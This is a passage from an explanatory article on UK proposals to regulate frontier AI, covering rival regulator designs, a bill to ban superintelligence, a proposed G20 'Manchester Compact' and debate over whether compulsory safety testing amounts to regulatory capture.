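Two parliamentary committees want a British law but propose different regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes a single independent body to oversee AI companies and impose sanctions. Byrne's business committee prefers a new regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Under that plan, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and block a release. The new safeguards would apply during development, when much of the evidence about alignment exists.

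Keeping the institute separate from the regulator looks wise. Companies now let the institute's researchers read a model's private reasoning partly because those researchers can't ban the model. If they could, company lawyers would probably want to examine every transcript first. The drawback is that the regulator would have to rely on the institute's judgement in a field where results need careful interpretation.

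A private member's bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September goes well beyond the question of who may test a model. It would ban artificial superintelligence and set up monitoring of the resources needed to build it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill.

Settling the September dispute would have taken an agreement with Washington as well as a British law. Parliament could bar companies from selling untested models in Britain, but it couldn't make an American company defy its own government. The company would have to choose which government to obey, and Britain might get the model late or not at all.

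Andy Burnham wants such an agreement to be international and has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for G20 leaders to settle at their November 2027 summit. Its four safeguards are human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and public benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that the institute should publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards listed what an assessor must receive, such as a model's full reasoning and an account of its training, they could help alignment testing more than the principle of independent assessment. The main obstacle is Trump, who dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" when Burnham raised the idea in September.

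### Would mandatory access be regulatory capture?

The companies that would face compulsory testing are now asking for it, which makes people suspect regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that a company with billions of dollars can absorb the cost of independent testing far more easily than a small one, so strict rules may protect the leaders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture before.

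The size thresholds in Anthropic's framework partly address this, because they would exempt small developers. But they don't help a company that has just grown past the threshold and has to compete with two or three established ones.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a more serious objection about who decides. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to list on the stock market. A slowdown on terms set by the leading company could preserve its lead, even if its chief executive is sincere.

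Neither objection counts against compulsory access itself. The public benefits from a tester who can read a model's reasoning, whether or not Anthropic also benefits. Capture is more likely to come through details such as who picks the evaluators, who pays them, what they may publish and what a company may redact. The business committee's plan addresses some of this by having ministers set the limits and a separate regulator enforce them. Anthropic's refusal to show MPs the unredacted METR report suggests that redaction will be the hardest issue to settle.
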